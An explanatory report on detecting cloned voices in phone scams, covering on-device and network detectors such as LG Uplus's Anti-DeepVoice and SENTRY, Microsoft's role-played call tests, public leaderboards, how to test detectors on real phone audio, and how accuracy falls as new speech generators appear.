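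The larger model needs a lot of computing power. The plug-in uses 1 GB of memory and one processor core, and takes 3.4 seconds to analyze five seconds of audio on a fast desktop chip or 4.2 seconds on a common laptop chip. It works on saved files and analyzes only their first five seconds. In a live call, the laptop would produce its first result more than nine seconds after the caller began to speak. The laptop could just keep up with consecutive five-second windows, but if the window moved forward one second at a time, each second of speech would need 4.2 seconds of computing.

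Many phones have chips designed to run neural networks efficiently, and developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, a technique called quantization. A model with 101 million parameters takes up about 400 MB at four bytes per parameter and about 100 MB at one byte. Phones already run much bigger models. *On-device Agentic AI* (Lee, 2026) describes how ixi-O's call summaries moved from a cloud model to a model with 1.2 billion parameters on the phone. But ixi-O writes a summary after the call ends, when a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

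A third approach is to design a small speech model for this task from the start. The Swiss research institute Idiap is trying this in a twelve-month project that began in May 2026. Idiap's *Proof Of Voice (PoV)* describes a compact detector for phones, browsers and laptops, built on a small model trained on synthetic speech. Idiap says the detector performed about as well as much larger commercial systems in preliminary experiments, but the pilot projects to count its false alarms are still under way.

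### From scores to a warning

The classifier turns the features into a score. Pascu and colleagues use the simplest kind, a weighted sum. SENTRY, the network detector by Banerjee and colleagues, combines two classifiers. One is a set of decision trees trained on real and fake examples, and the other is an anomaly detector trained only on genuine speech, which flags anything unusual. The anomaly detector might catch speech from a new generator, but on its own it had EERs of 29.9% and 43.2% in two tests. Adding it to the trees lowered the EER only from 1.31% to 1.25% in one test and from 5.38% to 5.05% in the other, and Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that these gains are significant.

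The window scores still have to be combined into a verdict on the call, because a detector that warned at the first high score would soon annoy the family with false alarms. Suppose the real son calls and speaks for 90 seconds in total, which fills 45 two-second windows. If the false alarm rate is 0.36% per window and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the call is 1 − 0.9964^45, or about 15%.

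SENTRY therefore uses a running average that gives recent scores more weight. In a simple version, with weights chosen for illustration:

new average = 0.3 × latest score + 0.7 × previous average

Suppose the running average is 0.1, the warning threshold is 0.7, and a burst of packet loss produces a single score of 0.9. The average rises to 0.34 and then falls, so the phone gives no warning. If a clone scores 0.9 in every window, the average climbs to 0.34, 0.51, 0.63 and 0.71, which triggers the warning at the fourth window. With windows half a second apart, smoothing delays the warning by 1.5 seconds. Smoothing doesn't help when the detector consistently misjudges a particular person's voice or phone line, because every score is wrong in the same direction.

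The last step is to get the user's attention. A pop-up is easy to miss with the phone at one's ear, so ixi-O also plays a sound. SK Telecom's app has two levels of warning, "Suspicious" and "Danger", and can also vibrate. The app labels the number as phishing after the call unless the user taps "Not Voice Phishing". That is sensible for a conversation detector that skips contacts, but if a voice detector did the same after a call that spoofed a son's number, it could label his number as phishing.

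SK Telecom also began alerting family members to suspected phishing calls in April 2026, according to the OECD's *SK Telecom Launches AI-Driven Family Alert System to Prevent Voice Phishing* (2026). A calm relative may be able to persuade someone who ignores a pop-up warning. However, the alert reveals the call to the relative, and a false alarm worries two people instead of one.

### On the phone or in the network

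A detector can also run on a phone company's equipment instead of on the phone. SENTRY is meant for the edge of the company's network, where it could protect people with old phones or landlines and use no phone battery. It could also cut off a call, which would protect a victim who would ignore a warning but make a false alarm much worse. The main objection is privacy, since the company's equipment would have to analyse its customers' conversations. It also couldn't analyse calls that an app encrypts from end to end.

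SENTRY's EER was 1.25% on what Banerjee and colleagues call wideband audio, compared with 5.05% on narrowband calls. The lower figure is too favourable for telephone use because their wideband audio keeps frequencies between 8 and 11 kHz, where the generators in that test leave their strongest traces. An actual wideband call stops at about 7 kHz. The two figures also come from different collections, with different speakers and generators, so the loss of high frequencies may not explain the whole gap.

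Every generator in both tests had also appeared in training, so the results don't show how well SENTRY would detect speech from a new one. In the narrowband test, the EER ranged from 1.6% for the easiest generator to almost 7% for the hardest, a voice-conversion system.

The network's speed advantage matters less than it may seem. SENTRY's classifier takes 220 nanoseconds once it has the features, but Banerjee and colleagues didn't measure the time to a first verdict, which depends mostly on how much speech the system collects. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's own paper, lists processing times from 89 milliseconds to 1.16 seconds per file for six commercial detectors, mostly as reported by their makers. The fastest has a real-time factor of 0.03, while the browser plug-in needs about 0.7 on a desktop core. A phone that reached even 0.2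 would be only a fraction of a second slower than a server.

SENTRY's feature extraction runs on a single Arm Cortex-A53 core, a design found in many cheap phones, so a developer might later be able to move much of the method onto the handset.

### Anti-DeepVoice in use

LG Uplus added a voice detector called Anti-DeepVoice to ixi-O on 30 June 2025, and describes it as the first commercial detector of this kind to run on the phone. It needs about five seconds of call audio and shows a pop-up if it judges the voice to be manipulated, according to Asia Business Daily's *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*. The company trained it on about 3,000 hours of audio from some 2 million calls, an average of 5.4 seconds per call, so the training clips were probably about as long as the audio the detector needs. The product was still in use in July 2026,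 when *LG Uplus Unveils AI Security Achievements* (Lee, 2026) covered the company's annual security white paper.

ixi-O also contains a conversation detector. It converts the call to text and passes the text to a compact language model, which LG Uplus trained on anonymised recordings of real phone scams from the police and the National Forensic Service. Having two detectors in one app makes the published results hard to interpret.

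GSMA's case study attributes an accuracy of 95% and about 5,500 detections a month to "the solution" as a whole. According to GSMA's web page on the same project, LG Uplus detected over 5,500 "manipulated voice calls" within one month of launching Anti-DeepVoice. The page separately gives an average of 2,000 suspicious calls a month for ixi-O since November 2024. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus to Block Voice Phishing with AI* reports that LG Uplus gave the same average at a briefing in July 2025, and the app had no voice detector for most of that period. The 5,500 is therefore very probably the voice detector's total for its first month, which the case study presents as a monthly rate.

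The case study credits the 95% figure to a "highly lightweight, quantized model architecture", which could mean either detector or both. It also doesn't give separate rates for false alarms and misses, or describe the test calls.

At the test's false alarm rate of 5%, everyday use would probably produce far more than 5,500 warnings. If 500,000 people used ixi-O and each received one call a day from an unknown number, checking all 15 million calls a month would produce 750,000 false warnings. Either the detector in use has a much stricter threshold than the one tested, or it checks very few calls.

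It is also unclear how many of the 5,500 calls were fraudulent. Some companies use synthetic voices for routine calls, and ixi-O can answer its owner's phone with an AI. LG Uplus also seems to have overestimated the losses prevented. According to the GSMA page, Anti-DeepVoice prevented KRW 290 billion in losses, or about KRW 53 million ($38,000) for each flagged call. If that total covers the same month as the calls, it is 2.7 times what all voice phishing victims in South Korea lost in an average month of early 2025. A more believable estimate would start with calls that the police later confirmed as fraud.

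### High frequencies on narrowband calls

At the launch, LG Uplus said that voice synthesis creates abnormal high frequencies that people can't hear but Anti-DeepVoice can detect. But any trace above the limits of narrowband or wideband audio is lost before the sound reaches the recipient's phone.

The explanation may be loosely worded. People can hear frequencies well above 7 kHz, so any difference that survives a phone call but escapes them is too subtle to notice rather than too high to hear. LG Uplus has also described the detector as looking for unnatural pronunciation, much of which would survive on a narrowband line. The company trained the detector on call audio, so it had to learn from whatever calls preserve. That holds only if the synthetic examples also went through a phone line. Otherwise, the detector may have learned to tell phone audio from studio audio.

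SENTRY's narrowband result suggests that losing the high frequencies makes detection worse but not impossible, at least for generators in the training data.

A developer can train the detector on both narrowband and wideband calls and set a separate threshold for each, but it will then miss more clones or raise more false alarms on narrowband calls. The phone could also display a message that the line is too poor for a verdict, though a fraudster could exploit this by deliberately calling over an old narrowband connection. A buyer should ask LG Uplus, or any other vendor, for separate error rates on narrowband and wideband calls.

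### What the available products check

Most products for ordinary phone users analyze the conversation rather than the voice. Google's Scam Detection on Pixel phones, for example, checks calls for scam patterns on the device. Google updated the feature in June 2026 (Bradley, 2026, *Your Google Pixel Is Getting Smarter At Detecting Scam Calls*). Such a detector can catch human impostors as well as synthetic ones, but it may miss a clone of a son's voice that asks for money in an unremarkable way.

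In July 2025, KT added a voice detector and a function that recognises known criminals' voices to its existing conversation detector, according to Financial News' *Detecting Altered Voices with AI* (2025). LG Uplus offers a similar function. This helps when criminals speak in their own voices, but a criminal who uses a cloned voice no longer sounds like the recording on file.

Google's separate Fake Call Detection checks whether a call really comes from the contact's phone and doesn't analyse the voice, according to InternetUA's *Телефонує "мама", але номер підроблений* (2026). Businesses can also buy voice detectors, such as the real-time system Jadhav describes in *Hydaway introduces real-time enterprise audio deepfake detection* (2026). None of the products in the table uses a shared secret to verify the caller, so families have to arrange that themselves.

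| Product | Is the voice synthetic? | Is the conversation a scam? | Is the call from the claimed device or number? | Does the caller know a shared secret? | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG Uplus ixi-O | Yes | Yes | No | No | iPhone and Galaxy users |
| KT Whowho | Yes | Yes | No | No | Android users on any carrier |
| SK Telecom A.Dot | No | Yes | No | No | iPhone and Android users |
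| Samsung Phone | No | Yes | No | No | Galaxy users with One UI 8.0 or later |
| Google Scam Detection | No | Yes | No | No | Pixel users |
| Google Fake Call Detection | No | No | Yes | No | Android 12 or later, with Phone by Google at both ends |
| Hydaway | Yes | No | No | No | Businesses |

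## Testing a detector on real phone audio

LG Uplus's 95% accuracy means little without a description of the test calls, because a detector can do very well on one kind of audio and badly on another. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni et al., 2025) tested Wav2Vec2-AASIST, a detector that anyone can download. Its EER was 0.22% on a 2019 collection that closely resembles its training data, and 11.2% on clips of public figures from the internet. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu et al., 2026) used the same detector as the baseline for a competition with compressed and noisy recordings in several languages. Its EER there was 42.6%, not far from the 50% that guessing would give.

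None of these three results comes from phone calls. Testing a detector on calls requires making calls with genuine and synthetic voices and checking the detector's output at the receiving end. This takes people, phones and time, so most researchers start with clean clips and imitate the phone line in software, as the "Hi!" study and SENTRY did.

### What a call does to a synthetic voice

*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, divides a voice-cloning attack into three stages. First, the generator produces a clean audio file. Second, the fraudster injects the file into a phone or plays it from a loudspeaker, and the network carries it to the victim. Third, the fraudster holds a conversation, improvising short replies to the victim. Each stage changes the sound, but most public test collections include only the first.

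*The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes* (Klein, Tak and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of codecs and lost bandwidth separately and found that codecs caused most of the loss in performance. The task was to identify which generator had made a clip, not to decide whether the clip was synthetic. But if codecs also harm detection more than lost bandwidth does, a test that only reduces the sampling rate to 8,000 samples a second, as SENTRY's did, leaves out the larger source of error.

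Room echo from playback can make detection much harder. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated room echo to one collection of clean speech, the EER of one of the best open detectors rose from 2.0% to 21.4%. Background noise raised it to 9.1%. Echo is also a problem for genuine callers, because someone on speakerphone in a tiled kitchen will sound much like a recording played in a room.

### Microsoft's role-played calls

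Delgado and colleagues used four kinds of data, which the table lists under the names they gave them.

| Data | Contents | Amount | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Public collections, plus new clips from five generators | About 1.7 million clips | Training and testing |
| Presented | Some of the same clips after a real phone call | About 70,000 clips | Training |
| Augmented | Genuine speech, with and without processing by parts of a voice generator | About 478,000 clips | Training |
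| Realworld | Role-played phone calls, called Fraud Academy | 2,263 segments | Testing |

To make the "presented" data, the team set up an automated system that called a staged call centre from two inexpensive smartphones. The system fed the clips to the phones over Bluetooth or through a cable into the microphone input, or played them from a studio or portable loudspeaker in an ordinary room.

For Fraud Academy, 80 people in different parts of the world phoned call-centre agents, playing both honest customers and fraudsters. They followed scripts but improvised much of the conversation. When playing fraudsters, they spoke through text-to-speech tools of their own choice. The participants used at least 16 types of phone, five types of loudspeaker and ten generators. The team cut the calls into segments with 20 seconds of speech each: 1,143 genuine, 295 with injected synthetic speech and 825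 with synthetic speech from a loudspeaker. None of these calls were used for training, but the training data may include speech from some of the same generators, since participants were free to pick popular ones.

The team compared three detectors. The smallest has 3.55 million parameters and works from a spectrogram. The other two have about 317 million each and use WavLM, a self-supervised speech model. The team measured how many synthetic voices each detector caught at a false alarm rate of 1%, after 2, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 seconds of speech, and averaged the six results.

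The best detector overall was WavLM-LLGF, one of the large ones, which caught 88.2% of injected voices and 76.3% of played-back ones. The small detector caught 89.4% of injected voices, a difference of three or four segments out of 295, so the two are effectively tied on injection. WavLM-LLGF was clearly ahead on playback but still missed almost one synthetic voice in four. Delgado and colleagues suggest adding a separate model to detect loudspeakers.

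A false alarm rate of 1% means about 11 of the 1,143 genuine segments triggered a warning. With so few false alarms, the rate in a larger set of similar calls could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. The recordings also come from the call centre's end of the line. The mother would probably answer on a mobile phone, and the second radio link could damage the sound further.

### Why realistic training data helped more than size

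On the Fraud Academy calls, the small detector trained on all three kinds of data did better than the large ones trained on Base data alone. The 70,000 clips from phone calls also helped more than the 478,000 augmented clips. On laboratory clips, the augmented clips helped more, reducing WavLM-LLGF's miss rate from 25.2% to 16.7%, while the phone clips reduced it only to 20.3%. A developer who tested only on laboratory clips would therefore have judged the phone clips less useful.

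This is probably because a detector learns whatever separates real from fake speech in its training examples. If the fakes are clean files, it may rely on faint traces that a phone call erases. A larger model can learn those traces more precisely, but this doesn't help once they are gone. Clips that have been through a call contain only the traces that survive, along with the distortions a detector must learn to ignore. All three detectors used audio sampled 8,000 times a second in every test, so lost bandwidth can't explain the benefit. All the training also included simulated codecs, so real calls must have added something the simulation lacked.

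For the phone clips, the team played only synthetic clips through loudspeakers, so a detector could learn that any voice from a loudspeaker is fake. That would help against fraudsters, but it might also flag a call in which a grandson plays his grandmother a real voice message from his sister.

Training with simulated damage can still help a great deal. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, trained a detector with simulated echo, noise, limited bandwidth, codecs and packet loss. Its EER on ASVspoof 5, a large public collection that includes phone codecs, was 1.4%, compared with 17.8% when it was trained with a simpler kind of distortion. The same training method cut the error of AASIST, a tiny detector with 0.3 million parameters, from 32.8% to 15.7% across 14 collections. Larger detectors made fewer errors on those collections. The error was 3.3% for a version of their model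 with 106 million parameters, about as many as the browser plug-in described earlier, and 1.5% for the full model, which has 590 million.

Microsoft's small and large detectors tied on injected calls, but they may not tie on other audio. It's unclear how much real phone data a developer needs. Klein and colleagues found that training on simulated distortion could work better than training on real phone recordings, but their task was identifying the generator, not detecting cloned speech. Delgado and colleagues compared real calls with augmented clips, which isn't quite the same comparison. Training one detector both ways and testing both versions on Fraud Academy could settle the question, but that collection is private.

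### The Podonos leaderboard

Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, launched a leaderboard for detectors in May 2026. In *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, it explained that vendors typically report an accuracy of around 99%, but buyers can't compare these figures because each vendor uses its own test set and threshold. By October the leaderboard had 28 systems. Thirteen were more than 95% accurate, and the best, from the vendor Neural Defend, reached 99.93%, with three errors in 4,524 clips, according to Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

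These results are far better than Microsoft's, but the test is also much easier. According to Podonos's code repository, *Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, half the clips are genuine English speech from three public collections, mostly of people reading aloud, and half come from about 25 generators. Podonos saved the clips in six common file formats, such as MP3 and WAV. They last 4.8 seconds on average, and none was sent over a phone call, played through a loudspeaker or taken from a conversation.

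The clips are public but Podonos keeps the labels secret, so a vendor can't simply train its detector on the answers. But most vendors run their detectors themselves and send Podonos a file of verdicts. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* lists only three commercial systems that Podonos ran itself. There is no sign that anyone has cheated, but a vendor could correct doubtful verdicts by listening to the clips or by looking up the genuine ones in the public collections. Since October, vendors have been able to submit only once a month, and they see each result before deciding whether to publish it, so disappointing results may never appear.

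Resemble AI, whose detector led the first releases of the leaderboard, may also have had an advantage. Some of the synthetic clips come from its Chatterbox generator, and a company should find it easier than its competitors to recognise speech from its own generator.

Podonos is right to score every detector at the threshold its maker chose instead of reporting an EER, which would hide failures at that threshold. In the June results, Reality Defender's system flagged 53.7% of genuine clips as fake, while Hive's flagged only 2.4% but missed 30.5% of the synthetic ones.

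The June release also included nine open-source detectors, whose accuracies ranged from 47.6% to 62.9% on a test where guessing gives 50%. One of them labelled every clip as fake. By October, one downloadable model, pellav2, had reached 95.8% and another 70.5%, but the other nine were still near chance.

Open designs may still work despite the Podonos results. DFBench (2025) is a similar leaderboard with the same number of clips in the same six formats, though it's unclear whether the clips are identical. Its best open detector is 90.6% accurate, and even RawNet2 reaches 71.1%, compared with 50.7% in the Podonos test. Podonos tested downloaded models with their existing training and thresholds, so a developer who retrains the same design on newer speech could do much better.

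Podonos has prepared two telephone versions of its test. The narrowband version uses five codecs from landlines, older mobile networks and internet calls, and the wideband version uses four codec settings from 4G and 5G calls. According to Neural Defend's report, no results for either version had appeared as of November 2026. When they appear, the results will show how much codecs and lost bandwidth affect current detectors, but not the effects of playback, packet loss or conversation.

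Neural Defend also reports that its detector was at least 99.69% accurate in each of the 12 codec and telephone conditions of ASVspoof 5. If so, codecs alone don't have to make a good detector inaccurate. But the speech in ASVspoof 5 comes from audiobooks, so it resembles a phone call less than the speech in Fraud Academy does.

### One threshold for many kinds of audio

Speech DF Arena is a public leaderboard that tests each detector on 14 collections, which together cover more than a hundred generators. It reports an average EER, which uses the best threshold for each collection, and a pooled EER, which uses a single threshold for the combined scores from all 14. The pooled figure is more relevant to a phone, which can't choose a new threshold for every caller's microphone and network.

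Average and pooled EERs can differ greatly. Dowerah and colleagues reported an average EER of 14.2% for the detector XLSR-Mamba, but a pooled EER of 20.1%. On the July 2026 leaderboard, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, the commercial system Whispeak has an average EER of 3.0% and a pooled EER of 8.1%. Within each collection, Whispeak's scores separate real from synthetic speech well, but a score that indicates a fake in one collection may be normal for genuine speech in another.

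The detector by Lin and colleagues led that leaderboard with a pooled EER of 1.5%. They had trained it on the official training portions of several of the collections, and it made no errors on two of these. Familiarity with the collections explains only part of its success, because it also did well on collections that weren't in its training data, with an EER of 1.3% on the clips of public figures.

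Few of these collections sound like phone calls. Modulate, whose detector came second, notes in its documentation that most are wideband and that they don't represent a system that works with narrowband phone audio throughout.

### Other languages

The RADAR Challenge, a 2026 competition, tested detectors on damaged recordings. Luong and colleagues gave the teams a practice round in English, then a final with 102,726 clips in English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The synthetic clips in the final came from ten text-to-speech systems, five of them commercial. The organisers damaged the clips at random with echo, music, sound effects, compression and gaps. They limited only one clip in ten to the telephone band, and all the damage was simulated.

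The best team in the practice round had an EER of 1.27%, which rose to 5.67% in the final. The EER of the final's winner rose from 4.63% to 5.10%, while another team improved from 16.0% to 8.0%. Results on familiar English recordings therefore only roughly predicted results on unfamiliar ones. The final also had different generators and heavier damage, so the rise may not be due to language. Luong and colleagues haven't yet published results for each language.

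Other evidence on languages is mixed. *Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) reports that large speech models tuned only on English still worked well in other languages, and concludes that the realism of the fake matters more than the language. But *AUDDT*, which tests Wav2Vec2-AASIST on many datasets, reports that the detector did severely worse on languages absent from its training. *DeepFense* reports severe differences in performance by language, speaker's gender and audio quality, even among detectors with high overall scores.

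The choice of speech model may explain some of the disagreement. *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection* compares 20 speech models and attributes the success of the best partly to training on many languages. Recording quality is another complication. Lin and colleagues' detector had EERs of 7.0% and 0.8% on two tests from the same Chinese competition, so Mandarin itself can't be the main difficulty there.

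An average over several languages is of little use to a buyer whose customers mostly speak one language. RADAR, for instance, doesn't include Korean, which most ixi-O users speak.

The table shows the best results from the four tests.

| Test | Audio | Threshold | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podonos, October 2026 | Short, clean English clips | Chosen by the vendor | 0.07% of clips wrong |
| Speech DF Arena, July 2026 | 14 public collections, mostly wideband | Found after the test | EER of 1.5% |
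| RADAR final, 2026 | Clips with simulated damage, six language varieties | Found after the test | EER of 5.1% |
| Fraud Academy, injection | Role-played phone calls | Set for 1% false alarms | 10.6% of synthetic voices missed |
| Fraud Academy, playback | Role-played phone calls | Set for 1% false alarms | 23.7% of synthetic voices missed |

The errors increase as the audio becomes more like a phone call, but the tests also differ in their detectors, dates and measures. Microsoft's study is the oldest, and this year's leading detectors might well do better on its calls.

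### How to run a test

A phone company or regulator could run its own test without Microsoft's resources. It should first ask the vendor which generators it used in training, then test with different ones. At least one should be a voice-conversion system, since Fraud Academy and RADAR used only text-to-speech. The genuine and synthetic calls should feature the same speakers. Otherwise, a detector might succeed by learning which speakers or microphones belong to which group.

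The testers should then make real calls to the phones that customers use, with the detector running as it would in daily life. They should test injected and played-back voices on both narrowband and wideband lines. The callers should hold conversations in the intended users' language rather than read aloud.

A test should include as much variety in genuine calls as in synthetic ones. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, criticise existing tests for using too few kinds of genuine speech, and propose testing detectors on many. For phones, these should include calls from cars, speakerphones and noisy streets, as well as calls with noise suppression, because many phones and calling apps now use neural networks to clean up the speaker's voice. *AUDDT* reports that Wav2Vec2-AASIST often classified genuine speech as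 fake after this sort of processing. Some training methods may encourage the mistake, since Microsoft's augmented data and one of the Arena's collections label genuine speech as fake once a neural network has reprocessed it.

The vendor must set the threshold before the test, using calls that are not in the test, and keep it unchanged. Reporting an equal error rate (EER) does not replace testing at a fixed threshold. The next table shows WavLM-LLGF's results on most of ASVspoof 5 after training on different combinations of Microsoft's data.

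| Training data | EER | Synthetic voices missed at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.2% | 46.7% |
| Base and augmented | 5.5% | 48.4% |
| Base and presented | 4.4% | 28.4% |
| All three | 3.8% | 33.8% |

The third version catches more synthetic voices than the last at a false alarm rate of 1%, although a buyer comparing EERs would choose the last. Even the version with an EER of 3.8% misses one in three synthetic voices at that rate, and 1% may still be too high for a phone that checks every call.

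The results should show how performance changes with the amount of speech, for example after 2, 5, 10 and 15 seconds from the caller. Microsoft's averages don't show this. A detector that catches 60% of synthetic voices after two seconds and 95% after fifteen would have about the same average as one that catches 78% at both points. The first is better for long calls, and the second is better when the synthetic voice speaks only briefly. The testers should also count false alarms per call, not just per window.

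A test must also count calls on which the detector gives no verdict, because if the voice is synthetic, the person answering gets no warning, just as with a miss. Reality Defender's system rejected 17.2% of Podonos' clips, including all those shorter than 1.5 seconds, and its accuracy was calculated only on the rest. Corsound AI's system rejected 14.3% and missed 23.1% of the synthetic clips it accepted. If it rejected real and synthetic clips equally often, about 34% of all the synthetic clips went undetected.

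The number of genuine calls needed depends on how low a false alarm rate the vendor promises. If a detector flags none of 300 genuine calls, the testers can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 calls without a false alarm. These figures assume that the calls are independent, but a detector that misjudges one person's voice will probably misjudge it again. Testing 3,000 calls from 1,000 people therefore gives much better evidence than testing 3,000 calls from 30 people.

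## Keeping a detector current as generators change

A test measures a detector's performance against the generators that existed at the time. Developers keep releasing new ones, and those in Müller and Choong's listening game already spanned ten design families. An old detector misses speech from some new generators as soon as they come out, but catches speech from others without an update because they closely resemble earlier generators. Its accuracy therefore doesn't fall at a steady rate and depends heavily on which generators fraudsters use.

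### Why some new generators escape

Many text-to-speech systems work in two stages. The first turns the text into a compact description of the sound, such as a spectrogram, and the second, often a component called a vocoder, turns that description into a waveform. Both stages can leave small flaws. According to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026), today's best detectors essentially look for low-level flaws in the waveform, and training on known fakes makes them too specific to the generators that produced those fakes. A generator with a new design leaves different flaws, which the detector hasn't been trained to detect.

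Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used *AUDETER*, a collection of about three million synthetic clips from 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, to train a large detector on genuine speech plus the output of one generator. They then tested it on the other generators' output. The table gives some of the EERs.

| Generator used in training | Spark-TTS (2025) | F5-TTS (2025) | XTTS (2024) | ChatTTS (2024) |
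|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spark-TTS | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 52.4% |
| F5-TTS | 8.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 44.2% |
| XTTS | 24.2% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 58.1% |
| VITS (2021) | 7.1% | 34.9% | 0.0% | 57.4% |

Each detector was perfect on the generator it was trained on, where the table includes that generator. The detector trained on F5-TTS also caught almost everything from the older XTTS, but the one trained on XTTS did no better than guessing on F5-TTS. All four detectors missed speech from ChatTTS, though it isn't the newest generator.

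Detectors can also miss speech from a new version of an existing generator. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained the first stage of F5-TTS further and left its vocoder unchanged. The speech sounded about as good as before, but the same detectors made more errors on it. Retraining a detector on the new output cut its EER from 19.4% to 7.5% on a different collection of speech.

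Different detectors also miss different generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that detectors based on the meaning of speech do badly on generators built from language models, while another type does well on some of those but does worse on flow-matching systems such as F5-TTS. The paper promotes a vendor's product, but this finding is consistent with the table above.

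King suggests that detectors rely less on examples of fakes and mainly learn what genuine speech is like. Some detectors of this type do well on older public datasets, but SENTRY's anomaly detector, which worked on the same principle, was weak on its own.

### How much accuracy an old detector loses

AUDETER also tested publicly available detectors without retraining them. The next table shows results for one of the best, XLS-R-SLS, which combines a large speech model with a small classifier. The EERs are averages over AUDETER's four sources of genuine speech: celebrities, volunteers, the US Congress and audiobooks.

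| Year of generator | EER for each generator |
|---|---|
| 2021 | VITS 48% |
| 2022 | YourTTS 11% |
| 2023 | Bark 18%, OpenVoice V2 45% |
| 2024 | XTTS 13%, ChatTTS 18%, Fish-Speech 22% |
| 2025 | Zonos 33%, CosyVoice 54%, Spark-TTS 62%, F5-TTS 66% |

An EER above 50% means the detector tends to rate synthetic voices as more genuine than real ones. Three of the four generators from 2025 have that result, so the newest generators are the hardest to detect as a group. But VITS, from 2021, is harder than everything from 2024, so a single generator's age doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to detect. Unfamiliar genuine speech also contributes to the error. With VITS, the EER was 36% when the genuine speech came from audiobooks and 69% when it came from recordings of Congress.

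A better detector loses less accuracy on newer generators. In *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025) tested a detector with two billion parameters on 54 text-to-speech systems from the past eight years, grouped by when they were added to a growing public collection. The EER was 0.4% for the earliest group and 5.4% and 6.4% for the two latest. The detector still separated most of the new voices from real ones, but it is far too large to run on a phone.

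In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 30 Mandarin speakers and clones of them from three generators. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers with the same generators, but 24.84% on speech from eight new text-to-speech systems.

The second test had only 326 utterances, 157 genuine and 169 synthetic, with about 21 synthetic utterances from each new generator. An EER of 24.84% corresponds to about 42 missed clones and 39 false alarms, and with so small a sample the true miss rate could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 32%. The detector was also trained on only three generators, which is very little variety. The same detector had EERs of 3.5% and 4.6% on two large English collections from 2021, whose generators were not in its training either. So unfamiliar generators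 do not always raise the EER thirtyfold, and the modern ones in the small test were probably much harder to detect.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text-to-speech. None of these studies tracks how well detectors identify speech from newer voice-conversion systems, which a fraudster might prefer for a live conversation with the mother.

### When genuine speech resembles a fake

The technology that carries calls also changes. Some apps and low-bandwidth services transmit real voices with neural codecs, which are neural networks that compress speech and use a decoder to rebuild it at the other end. Many recent generators use the same kind of decoder to produce their final waveform, so a detector that learns to associate the decoder's traces with fakes may flag a real person.

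Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, passed genuine and synthetic clips from three collections through seven neural codecs, then ran seven detectors on them. In the worst case, a two-billion-parameter detector's EER on one collection rose from 1.0% to an average of 51.2%. Ordinary compression such as MP3 generally did less damage. It did the most at the lowest data rate, where the same detector's EER was 35.7%.

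Three of the seven detectors were trained on real speech that had been passed through a neural codec and labeled "fake". Developers use such clips as an easily made substitute for the output of generators they can't obtain. Abdullah and colleagues conclude that this training makes detectors especially fragile. On one collection, these three had EERs of 18% to 30%, against 6% to 9% for the others, but on the other two collections they did about as badly as the rest. The study reports only EERs, so it doesn't directly show how many genuine voices a detector would flag at a fixed threshold.

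To reduce errors on compressed speech, one team trained its detector on each clip twice, before and after compression, with the same label, and penalised it when its internal features differed between the two versions. The average equal error rate (EER) on compressed speech was about 13%, compared with 29% for seven existing detectors. But on uncompressed clips of public figures, the EER was 18.0%, compared with 8.3% for the same model trained without this method.

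Conventional phone calls don't use neural codecs, so the problem mainly affects calls and voice messages in apps. If an app or phone company adopts a neural codec, the detector will need an update even if no new generator has appeared.

### Noticing a change without labels

A maintainer can't track a detector's error rate on users' calls, because the phone has no record of which voices were real. Two studies instead look for drift, a change that makes calls differ from the training data.

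Wang, Ge and Yamagishi measure how much a new batch of speech differs from older synthetic speech. For each of the detector's internal features, they make a histogram of its values in each set and measure the distance between the two histograms, then add up the distances over all the features. For example, if a feature's values have the same distribution as before but shifted 0.4 higher, that feature adds 0.4 to the total. Later generators tended to produce larger totals.

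However, each batch contained only synthetic speech, so someone had to identify the speech as synthetic first. The method can help a maintainer with samples from a new generator decide whether to retrain, but it can't find unknown clones among ordinary calls. A large distance also doesn't always mean the detector will make errors. In a test with 12 generators, the newest ones showed more drift, but the largest detector still separated every synthetic clip from the real ones.

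Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors*, avoid the need for labels on new recordings. They measure how far each recording is from the genuine speech in the training data and, separately, from the synthetic speech:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the recording's list of feature values, μ is the list of the reference group's average values, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, d is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If genuine voices average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a recording with a value of 16 has d = 3.

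A recording counts as close to a group if it is no farther away than 95% of that group's training clips. The system accepts the detector's result if the recording is close to only one group, and sends the recording for review if it is close to both or neither.

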